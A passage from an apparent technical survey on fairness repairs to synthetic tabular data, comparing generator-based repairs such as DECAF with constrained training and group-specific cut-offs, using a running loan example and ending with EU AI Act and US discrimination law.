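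Van Breugel and colleagues noticed this problem in their Adult results, where every cut lowered AUC. A user who cared only about performance would choose the most biased tables. AUC on past decisions measures agreement with those decisions, so a lower score may mean the repair worked. In the loan example, a repair could lose the 0.04 of AUC, about a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing, without losing anything of value.

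The parity gap doesn't have this weakness, because it ignores the recorded outcomes, but equal opportunity does.

A lender could instead test against repayment, which its staff did not decide. But it only has repayment records for people it gave loans to, so the test still leaves out the applicants it refused.

### Planting a known bias

Biased labels can't reliably show whether a repair worked. One way to test the repair method is to treat a table's labels as correct, add a known bias, repair the biased table and compare the results with the original labels.

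Van Breugel and colleagues added bias to a set of 379 real credit applications by changing some approvals to refusals for one randomly chosen ethnic group. They fitted generators to the altered records, trained neural networks on the synthetic data and tested the networks against the original labels. They repeated the experiment ten times.

| Training data | AUC on original labels | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
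| DECAF, nothing cut | 0.713 | 0.511 |
| Ordinary GAN, ethnicity column deleted | 0.727 | 0.203 |
| DECAF, direct arrow cut | 0.877 | 0.099 |
| DECAF, cut for parity | 0.875 | 0.011 |

The same kinds of cut that had reduced AUC on the Adult dataset raised it here by about 0.16, because the test labels did not contain the planted refusals. A repair can therefore improve both fairness and accuracy if the test labels are free of the bias it removes.

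The numbers are less reliable. The table is small, and this is the experiment that the DECAF replication study could not reproduce. The original paper also gives conflicting results for FairGAN. In the main text, FairGAN removes about as much bias as DECAF, but in the detailed results its parity gap is 0.510, about the same as with no repair. The test was also easy for DECAF because the planted bias ran directly from ethnicity to approval, the kind of link DECAF is designed to cut.

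### Simulating the whole table

A simulation gives the tester control over every column. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a generator for this purpose. It produces tables with a chosen type and amount of bias. In simplified form, its lending example works like this:

score = a × salary − b × district − h × group + noise

true outcome = 1 if the score is above a threshold

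recorded outcome = 1 if (score − m × group + more noise) is above the threshold

Group is 1 for women and 0 for men. A positive h represents historical bias, in which unequal conditions make women less able to repay. A positive m represents measurement bias. For example, bank staff may give men more time to repay, so equally reliable women have worse records.

Baumann and colleagues trained random forests on the simulated records. With measurement bias, accuracy against the true outcome fell as m increased. Enforcing equal opportunity on the recorded outcomes did not help, and a tester without the true outcomes would have wrongly judged the model fair. Enforcing demographic parity or hiding the group column removed the bias completely. With historical bias, however, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy, and by more as h increased.

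A publisher could test a repaired table with a design already used to test corrections to individual models. The publisher would repair the recorded version, train models on it, and score them against the true outcomes.

The publisher cannot use this design to determine which kind of bias a real table contains. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses the same equations, notes that historical and measurement bias in the outcome are mathematically equivalent in this model. Either one subtracts a fixed amount from women's scores, so both can produce the same recorded table. They differ only in which column the tester treats as the truth, and that choice determines whether a repair looks like a correction or a loss of accuracy.

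The results also depend on the form of the planted bias. Hiding the group column worked because salary and district contained no information about sex. In another simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the bias lowered one group's recorded test scores but not its real ability. Hiding the group column then made the model less accurate and less fair, because the model could no longer adjust for the faulty scores. Demographic parity worked in the lending example partly because the bias lowered every woman's score by the same amount. Baumann and colleagues warn that demographic parity would work less well if the bias also depended on other columns.

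Other researchers have adopted this generator. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), for example, uses it to simulate repeated lending. But researchers can easily plant a bias that suits the method they are testing. Angelozzi and Arcolezi generated 30,000 records for their tests and adjusted the settings until the unfairness was severe. Souligne and colleagues matched each planted bias to the correction that should remove it. Such tests can show whether a method does its intended job, but a publisher should also plant biases that the method was not designed for, such as refusing everyone from one district.

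A repair that cannot remove a simple planted bias is not ready for release. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the repair works, because real discrimination may take a different form. Planting bias in real records also leaves the existing bias in place. If the bank added 50 unfair refusals to its loan table and the repair reversed them all, the repair would pass by restoring the original table, including its 24-point gap.

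## Using one repaired dataset for many models

Repairing data is attractive mainly because the publisher does it once and everyone who later trains a model on the data benefits. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that shares customer data with its engineering, sales and marketing teams. The company's leaders would have to check every model for discrimination if each team trained on the raw data. The hope is that if one trusted team cleans the data first, the others can ignore fairness altogether. Van Breugel and colleagues want the same for public data, whose users may not know that the records are biased or how to correct them.

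### Conditions for reuse

As with DECAF, data that are fair in use lead to a fair model only if the user's model is flexible enough, and is trained on enough records, to find the best predictor. Krchova and colleagues similarly say that the user's model must predict the outcome about as well as the generator does. The generator must also have copied the real distribution accurately.

The user also has to predict the outcome that the publisher repaired and care about the same protected attributes. Finally, the people the model is used on must resemble the people in the original records. A user can easily break any of these conditions without noticing.

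### A limit on every model's gap

If the columns that a model receives have the same distribution in both groups, any rule based on those columns approves the same share of each group. Every model therefore has a parity gap of zero, even one built to discriminate.

When the distributions differ, the largest possible gap depends on how much they differ. The measure is the total variation distance:

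TV = ½ × sum over all inputs x of | P(x | group A) − P(x | group B) |

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. No yes-or-no model can have a parity gap larger than this. To prove it, suppose the model favours A, and let S be the set of inputs it approves:

gap = sum over x in S of [P(x | A) − P(x | B)]

≤ sum over all x where P(x | A) > P(x | B) of [P(x | A) − P(x | B)] = TV

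The second sum is at least as large because it includes every positive difference and no negative ones. It equals TV because each distribution adds up to 1, so the positive differences and the negative differences each make up half of the total absolute difference.

If a loan model uses only savings, the distance is ½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2, so the gap can't exceed 20 points. The gap is exactly 20 points unless the model treats everyone alike, because otherwise it must approve only the high savers or only the low savers. If the model also uses the group column, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any gap.

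The distance also determines how well someone could guess a person's group from the inputs. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) measures this by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses in each group, averaged over the two groups. The best possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½TV. In the loan example, guessing "A" for high savers and "B" for low savers is right for 60% of each group.

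For a large table, a publisher can therefore estimate the bound by training a model to guess the group. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) and *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) both derive guarantees from this link. However, only the best possible guesser gives the true bound, and a weaker one makes the data look safer than they are.

Repairing the training data doesn't lower the bound for real applicants. However thoroughly the publisher corrects the approvals, 60% of A's next applicants and 40% of B's will have high savings, so the bound will still be 20 points. Nagesh and colleagues argue that their generator reduces any later model's gap by bringing the groups' generated records closer together, but this reasoning applies only to generated people.

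### Encoding every applicant

A publisher can lower the bound by releasing an encoder, a program that rewrites each record so that it contains less information about the group. Users have to run it on every new applicant as well as on the training data. In the loan example, the encoder could relabel a third of A's high savers as low savers. Then 40% of each group would be labeled high savers, so the bound would be zero and any model would approve both groups at the same rate.

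This encoder needs to know each applicant's group, but Shen and colleagues use the group only while training theirs, so nobody has to supply it later. On the loan table, their kind of encoder could reach a bound of zero only by making savings meaningless, because it has no other column to work with.

Even a bound of zero doesn't guarantee equal opportunity. Suppose the encoder assigns 1 to half of each group and 0 to the rest. In group A, the people with a 1 would repay a loan and the people with a 0 wouldn't, while the reverse is true in group B. A lender that approves everyone with a 1 approves half of each group, but that includes all of A's reliable borrowers and none of B's. Shen and colleagues prove a limit on such failures when the encoded data also predict the outcome well. If the groups repay at different rates, though, no encoding can both predict repayment perfectly and hide the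 group completely.

Shen and colleagues count synthetic datasets among these encodings. The comparison holds only if the same conversion is also applied to data about the people the models will judge, and publishing a synthetic dataset doesn't do that.

### Why no encoding is fair for every task

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful encoding can keep every model fair for every task. The paper requires fairness even when malicious users choose whichever rule discriminates most.

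An encoding can guarantee demographic parity in every population only if it forces models to treat everyone alike. Any rule that approves some people and refuses others must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. In a population made up entirely of people like those two, the groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points. For example, if all of A's applicants in a town have high savings and all of B's have low savings, the rule "approve high savers" approves everyone in A and no one in B.

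Equalised odds can fail even if the population stays the same. Suppose an encoding allows perfect prediction of both loan repayment and home ownership, and that 50% of A's reliable borrowers own homes but only 20% of B's do. A malicious lender could predict home ownership and lend only to owners, and so approve 50% of A's reliable borrowers and 20% of B's. Lechner and colleagues prove that an encoding can prevent this, while still allowing perfect prediction of both outcomes, only if each outcome is equally common in the two groups. (Exact opposites, such as repayment and default, are an exception.)

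The parity result applies fully to repaired datasets because it covers any rule, no matter how someone arrived at it. But it describes the worst possible population, and most real changes are smaller.

The result on two outcomes matters less for datasets. Malicious users can ignore a repaired table, so a publisher can't use one to restrain them. The table is meant for users who want accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model automatically satisfies equalised odds for the outcome it predicts.

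### Predicting another column

Suppose the loan table also listed credit card limits, and that the bank gave A higher limits than B at equal savings. A repair that equalises only approvals does not change the limits, so a model trained on the repaired data to predict limits would discriminate as much as one trained on the original data.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier methods this way in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*. They used each to remove the link between sex and income in the Adult dataset. They then trained neural networks on the output to predict income and, separately, whether someone's education went beyond high school. For education, they measured the gap by race. The last row shows their own method, UDF-MIX, at its strongest setting.

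| Training data | Income: gap by sex | Income: AUC | Education: gap by race | Education: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.8 points | 0.905 | 7.3 points | 0.769 |
| DECAF, cut for parity | 1.1 | 0.868 | 9.3 | 0.585 |
| TabFairGAN | 4.2 | 0.834 | 8.1 | 0.750 |
| FairGAN | 6.3 | 0.744 | 22.9 | 0.483 |
| UDF-MIX | 6.0 | 0.864 | 3.4 | 0.723 |

None of the three earlier methods reduced the education gap, although only FairGAN's increase was clearly larger than random variation. For predicting education, DECAF's data also kept only about a third of the real data's advantage over guessing. Someone who uses repaired data to predict a new outcome could therefore get a model that is both less fair and less accurate.

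That test changed the protected attribute as well as the outcome. A second test, on school records, changed only the outcome, from first-period grades to second-period grades. DECAF removed 66% of the gap in the first-period grades and 38% of the gap in the second-period grades. Some of the repair carried over, probably because the two grades are closely related. However, AUC fell by at least 0.20 for both.

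Li and colleagues propose repairing many columns at once. The publisher lists the protected attributes and every outcome that someone might want to predict, and the method reduces the mutual information between the two lists:

I = average of log[ P(protected, outcomes) / (P(protected) × P(outcomes)) ]

This is zero only when the lists are independent. Each listed outcome is then also independent of every combination of the protected attributes.

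Their generator is a small language model, GPT-2, which produces each record as text, one column at a time. UDF-MIX generates the protected attributes first and then draws the outcomes from a mixture:

λ × P(outcomes) + (1 − λ) × P(outcomes | protected)

It then fills in the remaining columns to match. With λ at 1 and a perfect generator, this turns the loan table into exactly the reweighed table, so the 20-point gap at a 50% cut-off returns. The education results are also unstable. As Li and colleagues weakened the repair in two steps, the gap went from 3.4 points to 8.0 and then to 3.5. The method also protects only the outcomes the publisher thought to list.

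Pouget and colleagues ran a broader test, using encoders on Californian census records and hospital records. They trained five kinds of encoder for one outcome, such as an income above $50,000, and then used the encoded records to predict four other outcomes. The encoders did reasonably well on outcomes closely related to the original one, and worse as the relationship weakened. On the hospital records, where the groups were patients under and over 60, some supposedly fair encodings led to larger gaps than the raw data did. Those encodings must still have contained plenty of information about age, or the total variation bound would have kept the gaps small.

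Pouget and colleagues blame the habit of judging an encoder by a single outcome. An encoder that reduced each record to a yes-or-no prediction of that outcome could score as well as one that kept far more information. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves a version of this, showing that for any classifier, some two-valued encoding is at least as accurate and as fair. Training the encoder to preserve the whole record improved one method's results on weakly related outcomes but worsened them on closely related ones.

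There is still little evidence on new outcomes. Li and colleagues tested only one kind of model, and Pouget and colleagues tested encoders rather than repaired tables. Almost every other test of a repaired table uses the outcome the publisher set out to repair.

### Dropping or adding columns

Many users will drop the protected column, often for legal reasons, and this undoes the repair in the closest fair version of the loan table. The version with parity at equal savings doesn't have this problem, because a model trained on it makes the same predictions with or without that column.

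Adding columns can do more damage. Lechner and colleagues prove that two columns can each be harmless alone but allow complete discrimination together. Suppose half of each group uses the bank's north branch, and half gets paperless statements. In group A, the north branch customers get the paperless statements, while in group B the other customers do. Neither column alone reveals anything about a person's group, but the two together identify it exactly.

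Suppose the bank releases real records that contain only branch and approval, and the approval rate is 48% at both branches. A model trained on these records has nothing to discriminate with. But if a user matches the records to a list of statement types, a model can learn the original approval rates of 60% for A and 36% for B. At a 50% cut-off, it approves everyone in A and nobody in B.

Synthetic records offer some protection because users can't match them to outside data person by person, but users can still add rows. If someone combines 1,000 repaired loan records with no gap and 1,000 records from a similar bank with a 24-point gap, the combined table has a 12-point gap.

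### Using a simpler model

A model trained on fair data can still produce unequal scores if it is not flexible enough. For example, a decision tree limited to one split, trained on the closest fair version of the loan table, would split on savings because group alone no longer predicts approval. But that version achieves parity through higher approval rates for B than for A at equal savings. A single split on savings cannot capture this difference, so the tree's average scores for the two groups differ by 9.6 points, even though the group column was available.

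There is some evidence that one repaired dataset can serve several kinds of model. At full strength, quantile alignment left an average gap of 0.02 or less in all four kinds that Krchova and colleagues tried. However, all four combine many decision trees and predicted the repaired outcome. FairFinGAN's results on the Dutch census varied much more between kinds of model.

### Judging different applicants

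A repair can overcorrect when the mix of applicants changes. In the closest fair version of the loan table, the groups reach parity only because A has more high savers, which offsets B's higher approval rates at equal savings. At a branch where half of each group has high savings, A's average score would be 43% and B's would be 53%.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. But a change in group sizes doesn't affect parity by itself, because parity compares the groups' approval rates. The gap between those rates changes only if the branch's applicants from either group differ from that group's members in the training set.

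The total variation distance also limits this damage. A model's gap can grow by at most the distance between A's old and new applicants plus the distance between B's. At the branch with equal savings, each distance is 10 points, so the gap could grow by at most 20 points. By contrast, a model with parity at equal savings keeps it however the mix of savers changes.

### Training on earlier models' decisions

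A model's decisions can become the next model's training data. Suppose a bank trains a model on the table with parity at equal savings and uses a 50% cut-off. The model approves all the high savers and nobody else. The bank's new records then have approval rates of 60% for A and 40% for B, so the gap has grown from 9.6 points to 20 after one round. The overall-parity repair, which starts with no gap, also ends up at 20 points. The bank would find nothing wrong with the new records if it checked only whether equal savers were treated equally.

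*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) simulated longer chains of models using images. In one experiment, each classifier learned from labels the previous one had assigned. Over 40 generations, accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15 points, and on one of them the parity gap grew by about 20 points.

In another experiment, too, each generator learned from the previous one's images. The images became useless for training classifiers after about 15 generations for the simplest dataset and five or fewer for the other three. On a dataset of celebrity faces, one gender eventually disappeared from the output.

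Someone without the original data could easily miss the decline. Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier in the first experiment with its predecessor's labels and found nearly 100% accuracy and almost equal error rates across groups.

The STAR correction rebalances each batch of training data. For a batch of 100 loan records, it would draw 125 candidates and aim to pick 25 from each combination of group and outcome. The candidates would typically include only 22 or 23 approved members of group B, so STAR would fill the remaining places at random from the other candidates.

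When only the classifiers formed a chain, STAR reduced unfairness on three of the four image datasets. It failed on FairFace, which contains faces from seven racial groups, because the first generator did not produce adequate images of six of the groups. When the generators also formed a chain, balancing the generators' training data usually worked better than balancing the classifiers' data. However, Wyllie and colleagues warn that reusing a small group's examples more often may also make that group's images deteriorate faster.

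Replacing half of the synthetic data with real data greatly slowed the decline, but it also reduced STAR's effect. The fully synthetic chains are a worst case because each model learned only from the one before it. The experiments also started from unrepaired data, so they don't show how quickly a repair would wear off. They are still a good reason for a publisher to keep the real records and base each new repair on them instead of on its own earlier output.

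### What to tell users

Users without the real records can't test for most of these failures, so the publisher has to tell them which uses it has tested. It could also offer to run users' models on its held-out records and send back only the gap and the AUC. Wyllie and colleagues recommend documenting the data's origins with archivists' standards for provenance.

The following entries would go with the fairness choices the publisher has already recorded. They describe the loan table after a repair to parity at equal savings.

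| What to state | Possible entry for the loan table |
|---|---|
| Outcomes covered | Approval only; a user who wants to predict another column needs a new repair |
| Inputs tested | Savings, with and without the group column; no added columns |
| Total variation distance between real applicants in A and B | 20 points for savings alone, 100 points if the model also uses group |
| Models tested | Each kind of model, its settings and the number of training records |
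| Results on real applicants | Gap of 20 points at a 50% cut-off and 9.6 points in average scores; AUC of 0.74 against the bank's own decisions |
| Expected applicants | High savings among 60% of A and 40% of B; test again if either figure moves by more than 5 points |
| Origin | Dates of the real records, name and version of the generator, what the repair changed, and whether any input came from an earlier model |
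| Uses to avoid | Measuring past discrimination, mixing with unrepaired records, and retraining on a model's own decisions without a new repair |

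## Repairing the data or correcting each model

A bank that needs only one model could train it on the original records and correct the model instead of repairing the data, either by constraining the training or by adjusting the finished model's decisions.

### Penalties and cut-offs

Constrained training puts a price on unfairness. Suppose the program that fits the loan model minimises:

error rate + λ × (A's approval rate − B's approval rate)

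The best model then approves members of A whose recorded chance of approval is above 0.5 + λ, and members of B whose chance is above 0.5 − λ. With λ at 0.1, the cut-offs are 60% for A and 40% for B. The penalty has the same effect as giving each group its own cut-off.

A lender can set the same cut-offs on a finished model without retraining it. In one method, reject option classification, the lender chooses a band of uncertain scores around the usual cut-off, then approves everyone in the band who belongs to the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else in it. If the band extends λ on either side of 50%, the decisions are the same as with the penalty.

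The loan table has only four different scores, so no single λ produces parity. When λ is below 0.3, the model still approves all high savers and nobody else. Above 0.3, it refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B. Exponentiated gradient reduction, a common form of constrained training, solves this by combining models. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compare it to a game between two players. One trains the best model for the current penalty, and the other adjusts the penalty to penalize the remaining unfairness. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

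On the loan table, the mixture would use the ordinary model five times in six and the extreme one the rest of the time. Each group then has a 50% approval rate. The lender approves five in six of A's high savers, all of B's high savers, and one in six of B's low savers. Someone adjusting a finished model could reach the same result by drawing lots among people with equal scores.

| Rule | A, high savings | A, low | B, high | B, low | Approved in A and B | Agreement with bank |
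|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for all | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 60%, 40% | 74% |
| Parity, group known | 83% | 0 | 100% | 17% | 50%, 50% | 68% |
| Parity, group unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 52% |
| Equalised odds, group known | 83% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 50%, 40% | 71% |

If the lender knows only an applicant's savings, parity requires giving high and low savers the same chance of a loan. Of the rules that do this, the one that agrees most often with the bank refuses everyone. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) notes that methods for adjusting predictions usually need the protected attribute at decision time.

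Constrained training can produce a model that doesn't need the group column at decision time, but the model then has to rely on other columns. In a larger table, it might learn to favour postcodes where B mostly lives. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) offers adjustments that also work without the group column at decision time. Both approaches are then limited to the information about group that the other columns contain.

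### Equal error rates without more loans

Equalised odds has an awkward result on the loan table. The correction that agrees most with the bank's records refuses loans to 50 of A's high savers, or one in six, without changing any decision for B. In both groups, people whom the bank approved then have a 67% chance of approval, and people whom it refused have a 25% chance.

The lender could instead aim only for equal opportunity, and reach it by approving more applicants from B. It would have to approve 40% of B's low savers, or 120 people. That would lower agreement with the bank's decisions by 7 points instead of 3, because the bank had refused most of them. An algorithm that treats those refusals as correct will therefore equalize opportunity by approving fewer applicants from A.

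Parity corrections also use the bank's decisions to choose whom to approve, but not to measure the gap between groups. They are therefore usually the better choice for historical bias, unless the lender has an outcome more trustworthy than those decisions, such as repayment.

### Simple cut-offs against constrained training

Constrained training is often considered the better method. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says it typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it pursues both at once. But Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that simple group-specific cut-offs did at least as well.

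They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five were American census tables with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, from the collection that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. For each of these, the researchers tried 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including models without any correction, with 50 random settings of each. They aimed for equalised odds across four racial groups.

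Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes made cut-offs look worse in earlier studies. Researchers often required cut-offs to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a gap. They also compared methods that started from models of different quality, so a method could look better only because its starting model was better.

To deal with the difference in quality, they "unprocess" each model, which means choosing the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness. This reveals how accurate the underlying scores could be without a fairness constraint. The full procedure was:

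1. Unprocess all 1,000 models and select the most accurate one on a validation set.
2. For each permitted gap in error rates, in steps of one percentage point, find the group cut-offs that give this model the highest accuracy.
3. Compare these versions with all 1,000 original models on separate test records.

On every dataset, the single adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The selected model always used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On three of the five census tables, it had been trained with a fairness method, but the researchers attribute its success to its more accurate scores. They suggest that some fairness methods may benefit from using more computing power. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

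Theory supports the result. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that adjusting a model gives a nearly optimal trade-off if its scores are close to the best possible predictions. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework* cites a related result that adjustment matches constrained training if the scores are accurate on average within many overlapping subgroups. Theoretical counterexamples exist for some types of model and some measures of error, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data.

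Their experiment provides less evidence about repaired datasets. The two methods that altered the training data gave poor trade-offs, but neither was a synthetic data generator. One re-encodes records to hide group membership, and the other removes correlations with the protected attribute. The experiment also measured accuracy against the recorded outcomes, so a repair that corrected unfair labels would not have scored as more accurate.

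### Corrections on private synthetic data

Someone who downloads a synthetic table may want to correct a model trained on it without access to the original records. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether standard corrections still work in that situation. They used Adult, COMPAS, census records from Utah and simulated data with planted bias. For each dataset, they compared training on real data with training on private synthetic data, each with and without a fairness correction. They ran all the final tests on real held-out records or untouched simulated ones.

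They trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost at 12 privacy levels, from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The main results used AIM, one of the two count-based private generators they tested.

| Correction | What it changes | Result with AIM's data |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights of the training records | Smaller parity gaps, but some loss of accuracy |
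| Disparate impact remover | Other columns, to make the groups more alike | Little effect, and sometimes worse |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes records to hide the group | Gaps often near zero, but a large loss of accuracy |
| Exponentiated gradient | Training, with an adjustable penalty | Moderate improvement, with accuracy mostly intact |
| Grid search | Training, with a fixed list of penalties to try | Little or no consistent improvement |
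| Reject option | Decisions near the cut-off | Large reductions, with a moderate loss of accuracy |
| Equalised odds | Decisions, changed at random at different rates for each group | Large reductions, with accuracy often close to the uncorrected model's |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Decisions, while trying to keep scores meaningful as probabilities | Mixed |

Adjusting predictions gave the most consistent trade-offs, mainly because of the reject option and equalised odds. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that these methods use whatever predictive information remains despite the privacy noise, whereas the other methods have to learn a correction from noisy records.

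Across all comparisons, the corrections reduced the equal opportunity gap by an average of 11.9 points and the parity gap by 8.8 points, relative to uncorrected models trained on the same synthetic data. Each gap narrowed in about three-quarters of the comparisons. But the accuracy gap between groups widened by 2 points on average and narrowed in only 40% of comparisons, so whether the corrections appear to help depends on the measure used.

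To compare the stages, the researchers combined performance and fairness into one score:

distance from ideal = √[½ × (1 − performance)² + ½ × gap²]

Performance was either accuracy or the F1 score, and the gap was in either parity or equal opportunity. The best adjustment of predictions scored 0.020 lower (better) than the best change to the data and 0.029 lower than the best constrained training. It scored better in 73% and 79% of the comparisons, respectively. These differences are substantial, since eliminating a 10-point gap in a model with 80% accuracy lowers the score by only 0.017.

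Adjusting predictions had an advantage in this test because the researchers set the adjustments using real records, while the other methods used only synthetic ones. When they set the adjustments using private synthetic records instead, the ranking stayed the same, though the noise had a more noticeable effect below ε = 1. Trying 25 settings for each form of constrained training didn't change the ranking either.

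Correcting a model with synthetic records alone does not weaken the differential privacy guarantee for the people in the original data. If a developer uses additional real records to set the cut-offs, the guarantee does not cover the people in those records.

The choice of generator limited what any correction could achieve. Corrections reduced the gaps with MST, the other private generator, but predictive performance stayed well below that of models trained on real data, even with little privacy noise. Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore recommend starting with a generator that preserves predictive information, such as AIM, and adjusting the predictions afterwards. They tested only two-group comparisons and yes-or-no outcomes, and neither generator had a built-in fairness repair.

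### Repairs and corrections in the same test

Golob and colleagues added repaired data to the same benchmark. They cut links inside MST, trained XGBoost on its output and compared the results with the eight standard corrections. These are the parity gaps on real test records for selected methods at ε = 10, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.073 | 0.190 |
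| Reweighing | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| Reject option | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Equalised odds | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.040 | 0.415 |
| Direct cut in generator | 0.062 | 0.155 |
| Conditional cut in generator | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Parity cut in generator | 0.006 | 0.148 |

On Adult, the parity cut left the smallest gap, although Golob and colleagues describe it as tied with equalised odds. On COMPAS, equalised odds left a much smaller gap than any of the cuts, but calibrated equalised odds more than doubled the original gap. Developers therefore can't assume a standard correction will help.

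The models had learned very little. Always guessing the more common outcome gives an accuracy of 76% on Adult and 53% on COMPAS, and every method came within about a percentage point of that, except for one correction that did worse. Always guessing the same outcome also gives a parity gap of zero. Golob and colleagues left accuracy out of their comparison because it didn't distinguish the methods, and the benchmark did not report AUC. These figures therefore don't show whether a parity gap of 0.006 comes from a fair model or a useless one.

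A better comparison would use AIM, report AUC, and test both repaired data and group-specific cut-offs at several strengths. It would also test adjusting the predictions of models trained on the repaired data, since the two methods can be combined.

### Can users remove the correction?

Golob and colleagues argue that such comparisons miss the main advantage of repaired data. A publisher can't make the people who use its data apply fair thresholds, and they can drop a correction to a model at any time. The effect of a cut inside the generator is already in the published table, so users get it whether or not they know about fairness.

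This is a good argument for making a repair the default, but a much weaker argument about control, because the user still chooses the cut-off and can add unrepaired records or ignore the table.

Permanence also makes mistakes harder to fix. A lender can change a badly chosen cut-off the same day, but users can't restore a link the publisher wrongly removed. Publishing several versions of the table with different fairness targets would reduce this problem.

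### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, which include many used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for bias and take measures to correct it. The European Commission's *Article 10* page also lists duties covering the data's origin, its preparation, and assumptions about what it measures. A provider that trains on someone else's repaired table therefore needs to know how the publisher made it.

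The Act doesn't require providers to repair the data instead of correcting the model. It also doesn't specify a particular fairness measure, such as parity or equalised odds.

Bias checks often need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts its use. In July 2026, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the exception for such checks in Article 10(5) with a broader one in Article 4a. The exception had covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, but it now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. It permits these additional groups to carry out bias checks but does not require them to.

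Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its conditions include:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits access and reuse, protects the data and documents why it needs them.
- No other party receives or accesses the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

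The condition about synthetic data gives publishers a reason to produce good synthetic tables, but the final test of a repair still requires real records.

The ban on sharing makes it harder for a bank to give its customers' ethnicity to every team or company that wants to correct a model. A synthetic table may help if it does not reveal information about real people. The deletion rule makes later repairs harder to test, because publishers need the original group labels to do so. Publishers may need to justify keeping the labels while bias correction continues, or lawfully collect new data for each repair.

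Group-specific cut-offs fit these conditions poorly because the lender would need each new applicant's ethnicity indefinitely. Article 4a also does not make unequal treatment lawful under anti-discrimination law. Using sex or age does not require this exception, since neither is a specially protected category of data, but equality law still applies.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It postponed the main high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The permission to use sensitive data applies earlier, so that providers can prepare.

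### Group-conscious decisions in American law

American discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Using group-specific cut-offs to reduce disparate impact can therefore create a disparate treatment problem.

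Employment law is especially clear about using different cut-offs for different groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added disparate impact to the federal employment statute, but it also prohibits using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on several grounds, including race and sex, so a lender that openly gave one racial group a lower cut-off would face a serious legal risk.

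Models trained on a repaired table without the protected column do not explicitly base decisions on group. The repair to parity at equal savings still works without that column, but the closest fair version of the loan table does not.

Using group membership to design the repair could still be challenged in court. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results. The city needed strong evidence that using the test would have made it liable for disparate impact. The case did not involve training data, so it doesn't settle whether a repaired dataset is lawful.

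An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its credit rules. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, which the order did not repeal. Lenders designing a system need to check state law and the credit rules in force at the time.

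### The options side by side

| | Repaired dataset | Constrained training | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for one model | High, because it needs a generator, a repair and tests | Moderate to high | Low |
| Cost for many models | One repair, plus a test of each model | New training each time | New cut-offs for each model |
| Who needs the protected attribute, and when | The publisher, for repair and testing; users too if their models take it as an input | The developer, for training and testing | The developer, to set cut-offs; usually the lender too, for every applicant |
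| Control over error rates | Little, because the publisher doesn't control the model or cut-off | Direct during training, but needs checking on new people | Direct, if the outcomes used to set the cut-offs are reliable |
| Adjustability | Usually requires a new table | Usually requires retraining | Immediate |
| Who is responsible for the correction | The publisher for the repair, the user for the model and decisions | The developer | Whoever sets and uses the cut-offs |

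Adjusting predictions takes little work only if the developer already has suitable test records with group labels. If each of 20 teams has to collect its own, repairing the dataset once may take less work. An organisation that runs all 20 models and holds the labels centrally can adjust them all without a generator.

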